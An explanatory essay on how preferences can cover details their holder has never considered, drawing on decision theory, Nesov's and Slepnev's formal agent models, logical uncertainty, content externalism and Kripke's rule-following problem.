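# Preferences about details not yet known, and how reflection revises them

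## What does it mean to want something whose details are unknown?

People often want things they can describe only in outline. A voter may want a fair tax system without having worked out what the rates would be or who would pay more. Philosophers and decision theorists ask what exactly such a person wants, and what happens to that want once the person works out the details.

Suppose Anna wants a world where everyone is happy. She votes and gives money with that world in mind, but she has never asked where the happiness would come from. It might come from friendship and work that people find worth doing, from a drug in the water supply, or from a hidden manager who arranges everyone's life so that nothing ever disappoints them. All of these worlds fit her description. When a friend describes the one with the hidden manager, Anna says it is not what she wanted. The puzzle is whether her preference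 already excluded that world before the friend described it.

### Preferences and the descriptions they attach to

A preference is an agent's ranking of one possible state of affairs above another, whether or not the agent has put it into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". They are subjective because they belong to an agent, and comparative because they always set one thing against another. "Anna wants a happy world" is therefore, strictly, incomplete, because it leaves out what she ranks that world above, presumably the present one.

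People want some things only for what they lead to. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If the wood turns out to be damp, she will stop wanting it without changing her values. The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* reserves the term "ultimate ends" for what a person values solely for its own sake. If Anna had wanted universal happiness only because happy neighbours keep the peace, she could have tested each version of it by whether it kept the peace. But if she wants it for its own sake, she has no further goal to test the versions against.

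Two essays dispute the claim that people want everything else for the happiness it brings, which would make it incoherent for Anna to dislike any of the happy worlds. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* reports that its author also values freedom. He cares whether people reached their state of mind by their own efforts, and he would think less of a future controlled by an external puppet master even if nobody in it knew. This is one person's testimony, but it is enough to show that the position makes sense. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* draws on animal research. Experimenters gave rats intense doses of salt during their first ever spell of salt depletion. The rats had never experienced such doses as pleasant, yet they immediately showed the neural signs of wanting them. So an animal can want something without any memory of enjoying it. But a rat's craving is very different from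 a considered ranking of worlds, and the experiment doesn't show what people would endorse on reflection.

Decision theorists usually represent preferences with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the simplest version, an agent prefers A to B if and only if u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters in this version, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 300, 20 and 1. Comparing the strength of preferences requires a scale on which the differences between numbers also matter. Theorists typically build such a scale from the agent's ranking of gambles.

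Even the simple version needs a ranking that is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C) and complete (for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent). Completeness is a lot to ask of Anna, since people's rankings often have gaps even in small choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who has to pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four.

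Anna's phrase is also a coarse description, meaning that it leaves open differences a finer description would state. Coarse descriptions can make a preference look more definite than it is. For example, "I would rather have a dog than a cat" might mean that the speaker prefers having a dog and no cat to having a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, it might mean that she prefers having both animals to having only the cat.

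A coarse preference can leave a lot open. Let H be "everyone is happy" and W the world as it stands, and split H into H1, where people become happy through their own doings, and H2, where the hidden manager makes them happy. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses a rule called averaging, from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which places the value of "A or B" between the value of A and the value of B. Suppose Anna's utilities are 0 for W, 10 for H1 and −8 for H2, and she thinks H1 is 90 per cent likely if everyone is happy. Then her utility for H is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) = 8.2, well above her utility for W.

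Anna can therefore rank "everyone is happy" above the present world and the managed world below it without contradicting herself. Her coarse preference implies that she ranks at least one version of H above W, but it implies nothing about the other version. The example assumes that Anna has a number for H2 before she has thought about it, which is the point in doubt.

To find out how she ranks the two versions, Anna has to reflect, which means examining her own values by working out their consequences, comparing cases and weighing arguments. *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* gives an example. Bob supports a ten-year sentence for a theft of $1,000 and, on another occasion, a five-year sentence for a theft of $1,000,000. Someone then shows him both sentences together. He might insist that poor people deserve heavier penalties than rich people. More probably he admits to a prejudice, and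 next time he supports a longer sentence for the larger theft. Bob has no formula for punishment, and the essay expresses doubt that anyone knows exactly what he is doing when he names a number.

Reflection in this sense is a remedy for unclear values, which are a different problem from weakness of will. London and Mohseni trace this distinction to John Dewey and James Tufts, who in 1936 separated the person who knows what is right but fails to do it from the person who cannot yet tell how her values fit together. Anna, who never lacked resolve, is in the second position, where more of it will not help.

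### Two claims in tension

Two claims about Anna both look right.

One answer is that a preference can imply a verdict on details its holder has never considered. Without something like this, hardly anyone would have preferences about anything, since nobody runs through every case in advance. *One-step hypothetical preferences* offers a way to make the idea precise. It considers short hypothetical interventions, such as a question from a friend, an email or something striking on television, that would lead a person to think of a case and judge it, though not necessarily aloud. On this approach, Anna could have had a preference about the hidden manager all along, roughly as a lump of sugar is soluble before anyone drops it into tea.

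The other claim is that an agent who examines the details may find features she dislikes and then revise what she values. "Revision" here means any change in what she endorses after reflection, whether she has corrected a mistake about her values or acquired new ones.

The two claims are hard to combine in a single case, because the more Anna's original preference already settled, the less reflection can have contributed. If her preference already implied a verdict against the managed world, she learned from her friend's story that she had summed up her values too broadly, and her revision corrects the summary. If it implied no verdict, she formed one in response to the story, and the revision adds something new. Or she may really have ranked every happy world, managed or not, above the present one, in which case the revision reverses a preference she had.

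Bob's case raises the same difficulty. If he had been applying a formula, his odd pair of sentences would have been an arithmetic mistake, and the corrected pair would have been his real view from the start. But he had no formula, so it is harder to say what made the second pair more truly his than the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a preference ranking. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, because the agent already has a complete ranking that she could uncover by observation, introspection or logical inference. Others have several possible resolutions, and it is undetermined which she will reach. She cannot close the third kind at all, because the alternatives differ in ways she cannot compare, as in a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. From here on, a detail is settled if the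 agent's present preference already implies a verdict on it, whether or not she knows that verdict, and unsettled if it implies none. One want can have both settled and unsettled details, so Anna's verdict on the drugged water might be settled while her verdict on some gentler form of management is not.

Even careful writers such as London and Mohseni describe revision both ways. They say that inquiry resolves some conflicts, within a person and between people, by altering a value. They also say that their results hold because agents can specify more precisely the commitments they already endorse. The two statements are compatible if specifying a commitment is one way of altering it. Anna wants to know whether it is, or whether the specification was implicit in the commitment all along.

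The answer matters outside philosophy. Some people lose a long-term fear of death, usually after meditation, drugs or philosophical argument has changed their idea of what a person is. *My attitude towards death* (2022) asks whether such a change is more like an empirical update or a shift in values. If it is more like an update, the fear may be a mistake that many people make. If it is more like a shift in values, death is very bad by some people's values and mostly fine by others', even when the people are otherwise much alike. *My attitude towards death* calls both conclusions a bit weird. It draws no sharp boundary between the two kinds of change, but says that a given change can be much closer to one than to the other.

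Whether Anna's verdict was already settled also matters for anyone who acts on her behalf. Suppose a devoted follower had built the managed world the week before her friend told the story. If her verdict against it was already settled, the follower got her wishes wrong. If it was unsettled, the follower filled a gap in her wishes in one of several possible ways, and Anna could complain only that nobody asked her.

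*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) starts from the premise that values are malleable. A reader replied that polling people at various ages would sufficiently resolve whether their values change. Such a poll would show whether their answers differ, but it could not by itself distinguish a fifty-year-old who has acquired a new value from one who has worked out what she valued at twenty.

### Three kinds of ignorance

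"She had not considered the details" can mean quite different things, and the tension is not equally sharp for all of them.

Anna may not know some fact about the world, such as whether a four-day working week makes people happier. She could find out from a good trial and might then come to favour the policy, but only as a means to happiness. London and Mohseni place this kind of question on the epistemic side of a decision, which concerns beliefs about the world, rather than the axiological side, which concerns the worth of different states of affairs.

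She may instead be ignorant of what follows from what she already knows or has defined. This is usually called logical uncertainty, and an example is uncertainty about a digit of pi that nobody has computed. *Controlling Constant Programs* describes a short program that takes no input, calls a second program, and returns 1,000 if the second program returns 2 and 1,000,000 otherwise. The code completely determines the output, but someone who understands every line of the first program may still not know which number it returns, because she has not worked through the second.

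Anna's phrase has consequences of this sort. If grief excludes happiness, then nobody is in mourning in a world where everyone is always happy, and we can know this without checking. Her phrase ruled out mourning from the start, though she may never have drawn the inference and may not like it. Whether she ranked such a world highly is a separate question, because the phrase is only her description of what she prefers.

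Finally, she may never have drawn the distinction that a verdict would depend on. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange together. At first each sees two options, dividing the orange or fighting for all of it, and rates them equally. Then they notice that the arborist cares mainly about the seeds, for propagation, and the baker about the rind, for pastries. Dividing the orange has now become two options, one that suits them both and one that suits neither. Decision theorists call it awareness growth when an agent comes to consider possibilities or distinctions that it had not represented before. Splitting an option in this way is a refinement.

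The arborist in the orange story can be described as discovering what he already wanted, since he presumably cared about seeds long before he found the fruit. Anna's case is less clear, because she may never have distinguished happiness that people bring about themselves from happiness that someone arranges for them. It is not obvious what in her earlier thinking could have determined how she would judge the difference.

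A single conversation can correct several kinds of ignorance at once. Anna may have learned a fact from the friend's story, that such a manager is technically possible. She may also have seen a consequence of her phrase: taken literally, it covers his world. And she may have learned the distinction between earning and arranging. Learning the fact need not change her ranking of worlds. The other two lessons might have changed it, or might only have shown her what it already was.

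## How can a preference refer to details nobody has worked out?

Mathematicians routinely refer to things they have not worked out. Suppose the ten members of a club number themselves 0 to 9 and agree to give a prize to the member whose number matches the digit at a certain decimal place of pi. They choose a place so far out that nobody has computed the digit there. Pi has exactly one digit at that place, so the members have picked a winner without knowing who it is. If two of them later compute the digit and get different answers, at least one has made a mistake.

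"The digit in that place" is a definition, and the digit itself is its value. Anyone can understand the definition in a minute, though a computer may take weeks to find the value. The definition was complete when the members agreed on it, so computing the digit adds nothing to it.

Suppose Anna belongs to the club and wants it to honour the agreement. She would rather the prize went to the winner than to somebody else. The digit is settled but not yet known, so if it is a 4, she already favours member 4 over the other nine. Member 4's name means nothing special to her, and if someone asked whether that member should get the prize, she would have to answer "I don't know yet". When the computer finishes, she learns whom she has been favouring, but what she wants stays the same.

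### Nesov's proposal

In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed treating everything an agent wants in this way, as a definition whose value the agent does not know. He built on a model by another contributor, Vladimir Slepnev. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a deterministic world made of two programs. One program, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The other, world(), runs agent() inside itself and returns a number for how well things turned out. Neither takes any input, and agent() can read the code of both. The code determines both outputs, so it is not obvious what is left for the agent to choose.

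Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds 1,000. A reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Slepnev's code, world() runs agent() twice, once as the prediction and once as the choice. The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It proves that returning 1 (the closed box alone) implies 1,000,000 and that returning 2 (both boxes) implies 1,000. When the search ends, it returns 1, the action with the higher payoff.

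One of those two statements has a false premise, because this agent never returns 2. In logic a false premise implies anything, which raises the worry that the agent could prove that taking both boxes yields a billion. Slepnev answers that an agent that found such a proof would act on it. It would return 2, the premise would become true, and world() would have to return a billion, which the code of world() rules out. So if the agent's rules of proof are consistent, it cannot find such a proof.

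In the discussion under Slepnev's essay, Nesov remarked that world(), a single fixed program with no inputs, really describes how to compute utility rather than what can happen. He called this a prototype of the notion of preference. Slepnev agreed, and added that he had named the program utility() in the email where he first set out the idea.

Nesov then developed the remark in two essays. *Controlling Constant Programs* considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a differently written program, agent2(), that always returns the same output as agent(). An agent that looked only for explicit mentions of itself in the code would wrongly conclude that it controls its own choice but has no influence on the prediction. Nesov concludes that the agent has to work out from the two definitions how the outcome depends on its action, and that nobody should give it a list of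 those dependencies.

The second essay, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), no longer requires utility to be defined by a program. The agent reasons in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Nesov adds to the theory a symbol A, with an axiom stating that A is whatever the agent's program returns, and a symbol U, with axioms that define the actual utility. The axioms for U may transcribe a program like world() or define U in some other way. The agent looks for statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000", which Nesov calls moral arguments, and takes the action with the highest utility among those it has proved.

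A reader objected that definitions cannot extend a theory, since they produce no new theorems. Nesov replied that they do produce theorems containing the new symbols, though each has an equivalent in the old language. So an agent that adopts a definition of utility takes on all its consequences at once, even though it will never derive most of them.

These consequences follow in the strict sense. As Nesov explained to another reader, even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove what any program returns, provided it eventually stops. If agent() returns 1, then "A = 1" is a theorem of the agent's own theory. But the agent has limited time to search, and it acts before it has proved the theorem.

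Nesov uses "preference" to mean the axioms that define U. "Definition of utility" is a clearer name, because the axioms don't yet rank anything. The agent can rank its possible actions once it has proved moral arguments and combined them into a function that gives the utility of each action. Nesov's agent has to derive this utility function, which decision theorists usually start with.

### Why the definition matters and its value does not

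U is a single number, which makes it a strange thing to want. Comparing the Newcomb program with one that returns 1,000,000 whatever the agent does shows why Nesov chose it. Slepnev's agent ends up with 1,000,000 in both cases, so the two definitions have the same value. But the Newcomb program gives the agent a reason to leave the open box, while the other gives it no reason to do anything. The agent could not distinguish the two situations from the number alone, so all its guidance comes from how the definition connects utility to action. This is why Nesov holds that it matters how the constant is defined and "not at all what that constant is".

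Knowing the value of U too early could even make the agent's reasoning inconsistent. Suppose the agent already knows that U = 1,000 and then proves that A = 1 implies U = 500. It follows that A = 1 implies U is both 1,000 and 500. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the agent can also prove that A = 1 implies U = 100,000. It would then return 1 because of this spurious implication, and its theory would contain a real contradiction. A consistent agent therefore has to compare the consequences of its actions before it knows the outcome.

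Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the resulting kind of control as control over which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. The agent affects the definition's value because the definition depends, explicitly or implicitly, on what the agent does. The agent cannot influence definitions that don't depend on its actions. For example, Anna cannot change a digit of pi, although she can find out what the digit is and act accordingly.

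A reader of Slepnev's essay objected to identifying preference with a program. The function seemed a better candidate, since many programs can compute the same one. The choice of program also has practical effects, because an agent with finite resources may be able to prove things about one program that it cannot prove about another, even when both always give the same result.

Nesov answered that there is no function to fall back on, since a program without inputs defines a single constant. He added that a logical theory could define the constant just as well. The reader granted that this removed much of the arbitrariness, because a theory in the logician's sense contains everything that follows from its axioms, however they are written. But the reader said there would still be many deductive systems to choose from, and Nesov declined to choose one.

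His reply deals with only part of the objection. He is right that what the program computes cannot be the preference, because the program that ignores the agent would then express the same preference as the Newcomb program. But in the version where the predictor runs agent2(), an agent that can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same output will leave the open box, as before, while an agent that runs out of time before proving this may not. So a limited agent might behave differently in the two versions, even though they offer the same payoffs for the same actions.

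Nesov's construction suggests that two definitions could count as expressing the same preference when they imply the same utility for every possible action. He shows that a consistent agent cannot derive two utility functions that disagree about a possible action, because it would then derive a contradiction. By this standard, the two versions of Newcomb's problem express one preference, and the slower agent just doesn't know what its definition implies. Similarly, Anna might rank two descriptions of a tax system differently until she notices that they describe the same system.

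### A bet on a digit of pi

Working out a consequence can change how a person ranks her options without changing what she wants. For example, suppose someone offers Anna a choice between a sure 60 and a bet that pays 100 if a distant digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd. She can also pay 5 to have a computer find the digit before choosing between them. Assume she cares only about the money, values each unit equally, and thinks even and odd are equally likely.

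| Plan | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure option at once | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Take the bet at once | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Compute, then choose | 95 | 55 | 75 |

If she has to choose at once, she should take the sure 60. If she computes the digit first, she will take the bet when it is even and the sure 60 when it is odd, so the plan is worth (100 + 60)/2 − 5 = 75. Without the cost of computing, knowing the digit raises her expected payoff from 60 to 80, so she should compute it if doing so costs less than 20.

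The result does not depend on exactly even odds. If her confidence that the digit is even is p, computing first is worth 100p + 60(1 − p) − 5, or 55 + 40p. This beats the sure option when p is above 12.5 per cent and the bet when p is below about 92 per cent. Outside that range, the answer is too unlikely to change her choice to justify spending the 5.

Suppose the digit turns out to be even. Anna ranked the sure option above the bet before the computation, and she ranks the bet higher afterward. Throughout, she preferred 100 to 60 and 60 to nothing. In Nesov's terms, her definition of utility, the money she ends up with, has not changed, but she has learned more about what it implies. The bet was always going to pay 100, and she valued it at 50 only because she did not know the digit.

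The example is simple because Anna already knows how much she likes each possible payout. She only has to compute which one the bet would bring. In the case of the hidden manager, she has to ask herself how much she likes the outcome, and computing pi's digits involves nothing like that.

### Probabilities for facts that are already fixed

Standard decision theory doesn't allow the even odds in the table, because its rules for probability require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The definition of pi implies what the digit is, so by this standard a fully rational agent would be certain of the digit before anyone had computed it, and would never pay to find it out.

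In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, Hacking (2012) considers someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit even if doing so cost more than the prize. Anna's bet shows how odd this is. If computing the digit cost 30 instead of 5, computing first would be worth 50, and she would do better to take the sure 60.

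There is an argument for the requirement. If Anna is 50 per cent confident that the digit is even, she should be willing to pay 49 for a ticket worth 100 if the digit is even. But if the digit is odd, it is odd in every logically possible world, so she loses her 49 in all of them. Her confidence then commits her to a guaranteed loss, which looks irrational.

Hacking replied that the relevant worlds are those the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning, whether or not they are logically possible. Until Anna computes the digit, she has not ruled out a world in which it is even and the ticket wins, so given what she knows, the loss is not guaranteed.

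This reply might seem to excuse people who never bother to reason. Hacking answered that worry with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. According to the theorem, a person who will choose by maximising expected utility can never expect free information to make her choice worse, and she expects it to make the choice better if it might change her mind. Reasoning is not free, but she can use the same comparison to decide when it is worth doing. In the original bet, computing the digit would gain Anna 20 and cost her 5, so although she is not irrational for being unsure of the digit, refusing to compute it would be a mistake.

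Hacking's account allows Anna to be uncertain but gives no way to work out how uncertain she should be. Researchers in mathematical logic and computer science have tried to provide one with algorithms. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) describes the task as building a program that takes any sentence of a formal language and returns, within a bounded running time, a probability that the sentence is true. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's observation that any realistic agent must be uncertain about "the logically necessary consequences of its beliefs".

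Requiring the probabilities to respect logic completely would leave no uncertainty about Anna's digit. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation would always add up to one, for example, but everything provable in arithmetic would also have probability one, and that includes the output of any computation that stops (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016). Some algorithms gradually approach such probabilities, but this gives only weak guarantees about the intermediate stages, and every real reasoner is at one of those stages. *Inductive Coherence*, the paper that makes this argument, therefore proposes a stricter condition that also constrains the intermediate stages.

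*Logical Induction* (2016) takes a different approach, based on an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy or sell shares, so a probability of 50 per cent means a price of 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader that risks only a limited amount and computes its trades reasonably fast can make unlimited profits at those prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues summarise the approach in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

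The digits of pi show how this condition constrains the prices. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing the claim "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, though only one digit in ten is a 7. A trader could sell a share in each claim for 30 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, making an average profit of 20 cents a share for as long as the market lasted. A logical inductor has to correct such prices. *Logical Induction* states that if late digits are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the nth digit is a 7, for large n. The same reasoning gives about 10 per cent to each of the other digits. Five of the ten digits are even, so this method would recommend Anna's 50-50 odds.

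These guarantees constrain how the prices behave in the long run, over many sentences and many days, but they do not ensure that the price of one particular digit is accurate on the day Anna has to choose.

Accurate probabilities can also mislead an agent when the sentences are about its own choice. A commenter on Slepnev's essay considered an agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs, in a world that pays 1,000 if it returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose a malicious source of probabilities gives 99 per cent to "if the agent returns 1, the world pays 1" and to "if the agent returns 2, the world pays 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so the source was right about both even though the agent got 995 less than it could have. Anna's bet doesn't have this problem because the digit does not depend on what she does.

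### Are human values like definitions?

A person's preferences can go beyond what they have thought about. Anna favoured one particular member for the club's prize before anyone knew which member that was. Her friend might argue that she cannot have had any preference about the hidden manager before hearing of him, but the fact that she had not yet thought about him doesn't show this. Slepnev's agent also shows that even an agent with complete access to itself may have to work out which action its definition of utility favours.

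Both examples work only because somebody supplied a definition. The club members agreed on a decimal place, and Slepnev wrote the code. Nobody has written down what Anna values, and the analogy gives no reason to think that anything in her serves as a definition. Anything that did would have to settle her verdict on the manager before her friend told the story, and that verdict would have to be the same however she came to consider the question.

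The last condition is the hardest to meet. If two people compute a digit and get different answers, a third computation can show who went wrong. But suppose Anna rejects the managed world when one friend describes it, and would have accepted it if another friend had described it first. No similar check can show which verdict was the mistake. Nesov distinguishes the correct answers to questions about a person's values from the answers the person gives, but this helps only if something makes one set of answers correct.

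The only explicit definition Anna has is the phrase "everyone is happy", and it wrongly includes the managed world. Mathematicians sometimes have a similar problem. If a prime is a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, then 1 is a prime. This is awkward because every whole number above 1 would otherwise have exactly one factorisation into primes (apart from the order). With 1 among the primes, it has endlessly many. For example, 6 is 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. Mathematicians now word the definition to exclude 1. Their reason came from the theorems they wanted the word for, and could not have come from the earlier definition, which counted 1 as a prime. Likewise, Anna's objection to the manager cannot come from her phrase. If her preference settled the matter, some part of it that she had never put into words must have done so.

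In the discussion under *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov wrote that a formal agent's preference never changes, and that the agent can learn something new about it only by resolving logical uncertainty. He made an exception for humans who do not know what they want. For his agents, all reflection on values is computation, like finding the digit. Anna and her friend disagree about whether the same is true of her.

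Nesov did suggest a way to extend the idea of a definition so that it fits people better. Wei Dai, another contributor to these discussions, had told him that he could not know his own preferences until he had worked out what reality ultimately consists of. Nesov replied that a person may still know what process of discovery she would want to follow, and that this process can serve as the definition. Anna would then not need a list of acceptable worlds. She might prefer whichever world she would choose after thinking the matter through, and she could hold that preference today without having done the thinking. But this description fails to pick out a single world if Anna's thinking could lead to more than one choice, just as "the even digit of pi" fails to pick out a single digit.

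## What settles the details that nobody has considered?

Anna's wish for a happy world may have left open how she would judge the hidden manager, or some fact about her may have settled it before she heard of him. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about the similar question of what determines whether a word applies to something its speakers have never encountered. Some have extended their answers to what people want.

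### Water and arthritis

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Everyone on Earth has a double there. Putnam set the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. He argued that the word "water" still means different things on the two planets, because people on Earth use it for H2O and people on Twin Earth use it for XYZ.

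According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts, including desires. Content externalism is the view that what a person thinks or wants can depend partly on things outside her body.

In *Other Bodies*, Burge describes Adam, who lives on Earth, knows no chemistry, and hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. Adam's double says the same words, has the same experiences and would behave in the same way, but hopes for XYZ. Suppose that the only liquid within twenty miles of Adam is a pond of XYZ that somebody has shipped to Earth. If Burge is right, Adam's hope is unfulfilled, even if he drinks from the pond and never finds out that it isn't water. His hope would then exclude XYZ even though he has never considered a liquid that merely resembles water.

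Burge had earlier made a similar argument about a thinker's community. In Burge's example, Larry believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and when his doctor tells him so, Larry accepts the correction. Burge then imagines Larry with the same body and history in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community, Larry's belief is true and concerns a different condition.

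Suppose Larry also has arthritis in his hands and wants a cure for all his arthritis. A drug that heals his hands but leaves his thigh aching satisfies that desire in the first community but not in the second. He would probably complain in both, since he also wants his thigh to stop hurting, whatever doctors call it.

Critics doubt that such stories show as much as Burge thinks. Tim Crane argues that the patient has the same, wider concept in both communities, because he is disposed to apply the word in the same way in each. If so, experts cannot settle the details of what the patient wants without his knowledge. Paul Boghossian describes a Dry Earth, whose inhabitants are our duplicates but only imagine the liquid in their lakes and taps. If the local liquid helps to determine what a thirsty person wants, it is hard to say what these people want.

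### A thing, or whatever fits a description

Wanting a particular thing is different from wanting whatever fits a description. In Burge's *Other Bodies*, a man named Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If someone had put an identical-looking rotten apple there instead, Burge says, Alfred would have applied the same thought to that apple, and the thought would have been false.

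Desires can attach to objects in the same way. Suppose Alfred wants a particular apple because his daughter picked it. Anyone who swaps it for an equally good one has cheated him, and he may still want it after learning that it is rotten. If he just wants a wholesome apple, the swap does him no harm, and the rotten apple could never have satisfied him.

On Burge's account, Adam hopes for a particular kind of stuff, though not for any particular glassful of it, and chemists can discover what that stuff is. Putnam compared "water" to words like "here" and "now", which pick out different things depending on who uses them and where. Two people in different towns who both hope for rain "here" share a hope in one sense, and on this comparison so do Adam and his double. Burge rejects the comparison because English speakers use "water" for H2O wherever they are, and he concludes that the two men's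 hopes themselves differ. On either view, the chemistry of the local rivers helps to settle which liquid would fulfil Adam's hope.

But if Adam only wants something clear and drinkable, the pond will do. Jackson's *Narrow Content and Representation* offers a notion of content that suits this kind of want. Desires, like beliefs, divide the possibilities into those that fit them and those that don't. Adam and his double, if both had this want, would divide the possibilities in the same way, and chemistry would not determine what either of them wants.

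Externalism therefore gives Anna only limited help. Her phrase "everyone is happy" is a description, and no existing world fixes what it refers to in the way that the liquid in rivers fixes what "water" refers to. She might defer to psychologists about happiness, as Larry defers to his doctor about arthritis. But if they told her that people in the managed world are happy, she could believe them and still not want that world, because her objection is not about what the word "happy" covers.

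### Wants that are narrower than their wording

Perhaps, then, Anna wanted something narrower than what she said. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that such wants are common. In their example, Millie says that she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, so she leaves it there. They argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Millie is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, so drinking it would not satisfy her desire, even though it is true that she wants to drink milk. This contradicts the usual view that if someone wants to drink milk, any drink of milk would satisfy that desire.

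Someone might object that Millie is disposed to drink it, but a stronger desire, such as not wanting to be sick, stops her. In reply, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, who wants a tree in her backyard by tonight to hide her neighbour's full-size copy of *David*. The only trees available are bonsais. A helper offers to plant one for free, where it would be in nobody's way, and Trina doesn't care whether he does. She has nothing against the bonsai, so no opposing desire can explain her indifference. A bonsai was never the kind of tree she wanted, even though she only said "a tree".

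Anna might be like Millie and Trina. Suppose that while she was still campaigning for universal happiness, someone had offered to install the hidden manager. If she would not have felt inclined to accept, that is evidence that her desire already excluded him.

But Millie knows what spoiled milk is like, and Trina knows what the tree is for. Anna, by contrast, wants universal happiness for its own sake and had never thought about who might arrange it. If she had any disposition towards the manager, it could appear only after someone described him to her, and her response might depend on how they described him.

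### Kripke's sceptic

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt about whether dispositions, or anything else, can settle a new case. A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 might be asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both operations. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour, and asks which fact shows that she meant plus.

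According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke sets two conditions for an answer. The fact must determine the right result for every sum, including those she will never do. It must also show why she is justified in giving that result, which takes more than predicting that she will give it.

No candidate that Kripke considers meets both conditions. If she remembers an instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction too. Her dispositions don't cover numbers too long for her to take in, and some of them are dispositions to make mistakes. A mental image or a special feeling of meaning plus doesn't determine how she should answer a new sum.

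The same challenge applies to desires. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who desires to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 satisfies the desire by smoking that cigar, not a Café Crème, and the sceptic can ask what makes this so. He can also ask what makes Anna's desire one for universal happiness or one for universal happiness without a hidden manager, since everything she said and did before her friend's story may fit both equally well.

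Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and most of the replies look for the missing fact. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, argues that many of these replies work better as accounts of thought than of language. People usually speak intentionally, so a word's meaning has to be able to guide them in using it. The mind's most basic way of representing things cannot be an intentional action, because intentions already represent things. A theory of thought therefore doesn't have to meet Kripke's demand for guidance.

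The philosopher Jared Warren, for example, holds that the responses that count are those a person would give in the great majority of normal situations and would still give if she checked and rechecked, which rules out many slips. He handles very long sums by building complex dispositions out of simple ones, such as those for adding single digits. Critics object that he cannot say which situations are normal without assuming what the person means, and that he has not explained why only the error-free dispositions should count.

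On Warren's account, Anna's verdict on the manager was settled if she would reach it in nearly all normal ways of considering him and keep it on a second look. This test is usable, but its weak point is the word "normal". A calm conversation presumably counts as normal and a fever doesn't, but it is hard to say whether a friend who tells the story with great skill is helping Anna see her own view or interfering with it.

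David Lewis proposed that thoughts are about the most natural properties that fit the evidence, meaning those that match real divisions in the world. On this view, plus is a better candidate than quus, because quus has an arbitrary break at 57. But "happy" and "happy without being managed" are both sensible things to want, so naturalness may not settle which one Anna wanted. Other philosophers explain what thoughts are about in terms of conscious experience. Burge treats representation as basic and holds that evolution gave people some of their capacities for it. Even if one of these accounts explains how Anna can think about happiness at all, we would still need a reason to think her earlier thoughts covered the manager.

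The sceptic's argument is too sweeping to decide the matter against her. If it works, nothing settles whether 125 was the right answer or whether Millie wanted milk. Every detail of every want would be unsettled, not just the hidden manager.

### Open texture

In 1945, Friedrich Waismann described a more limited kind of gap, called open texture. A word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Shapiro (2025) notes in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* that such cases typically arise unexpectedly, while the doubtful cases of a vague word like "heap" lie along a gradual series.

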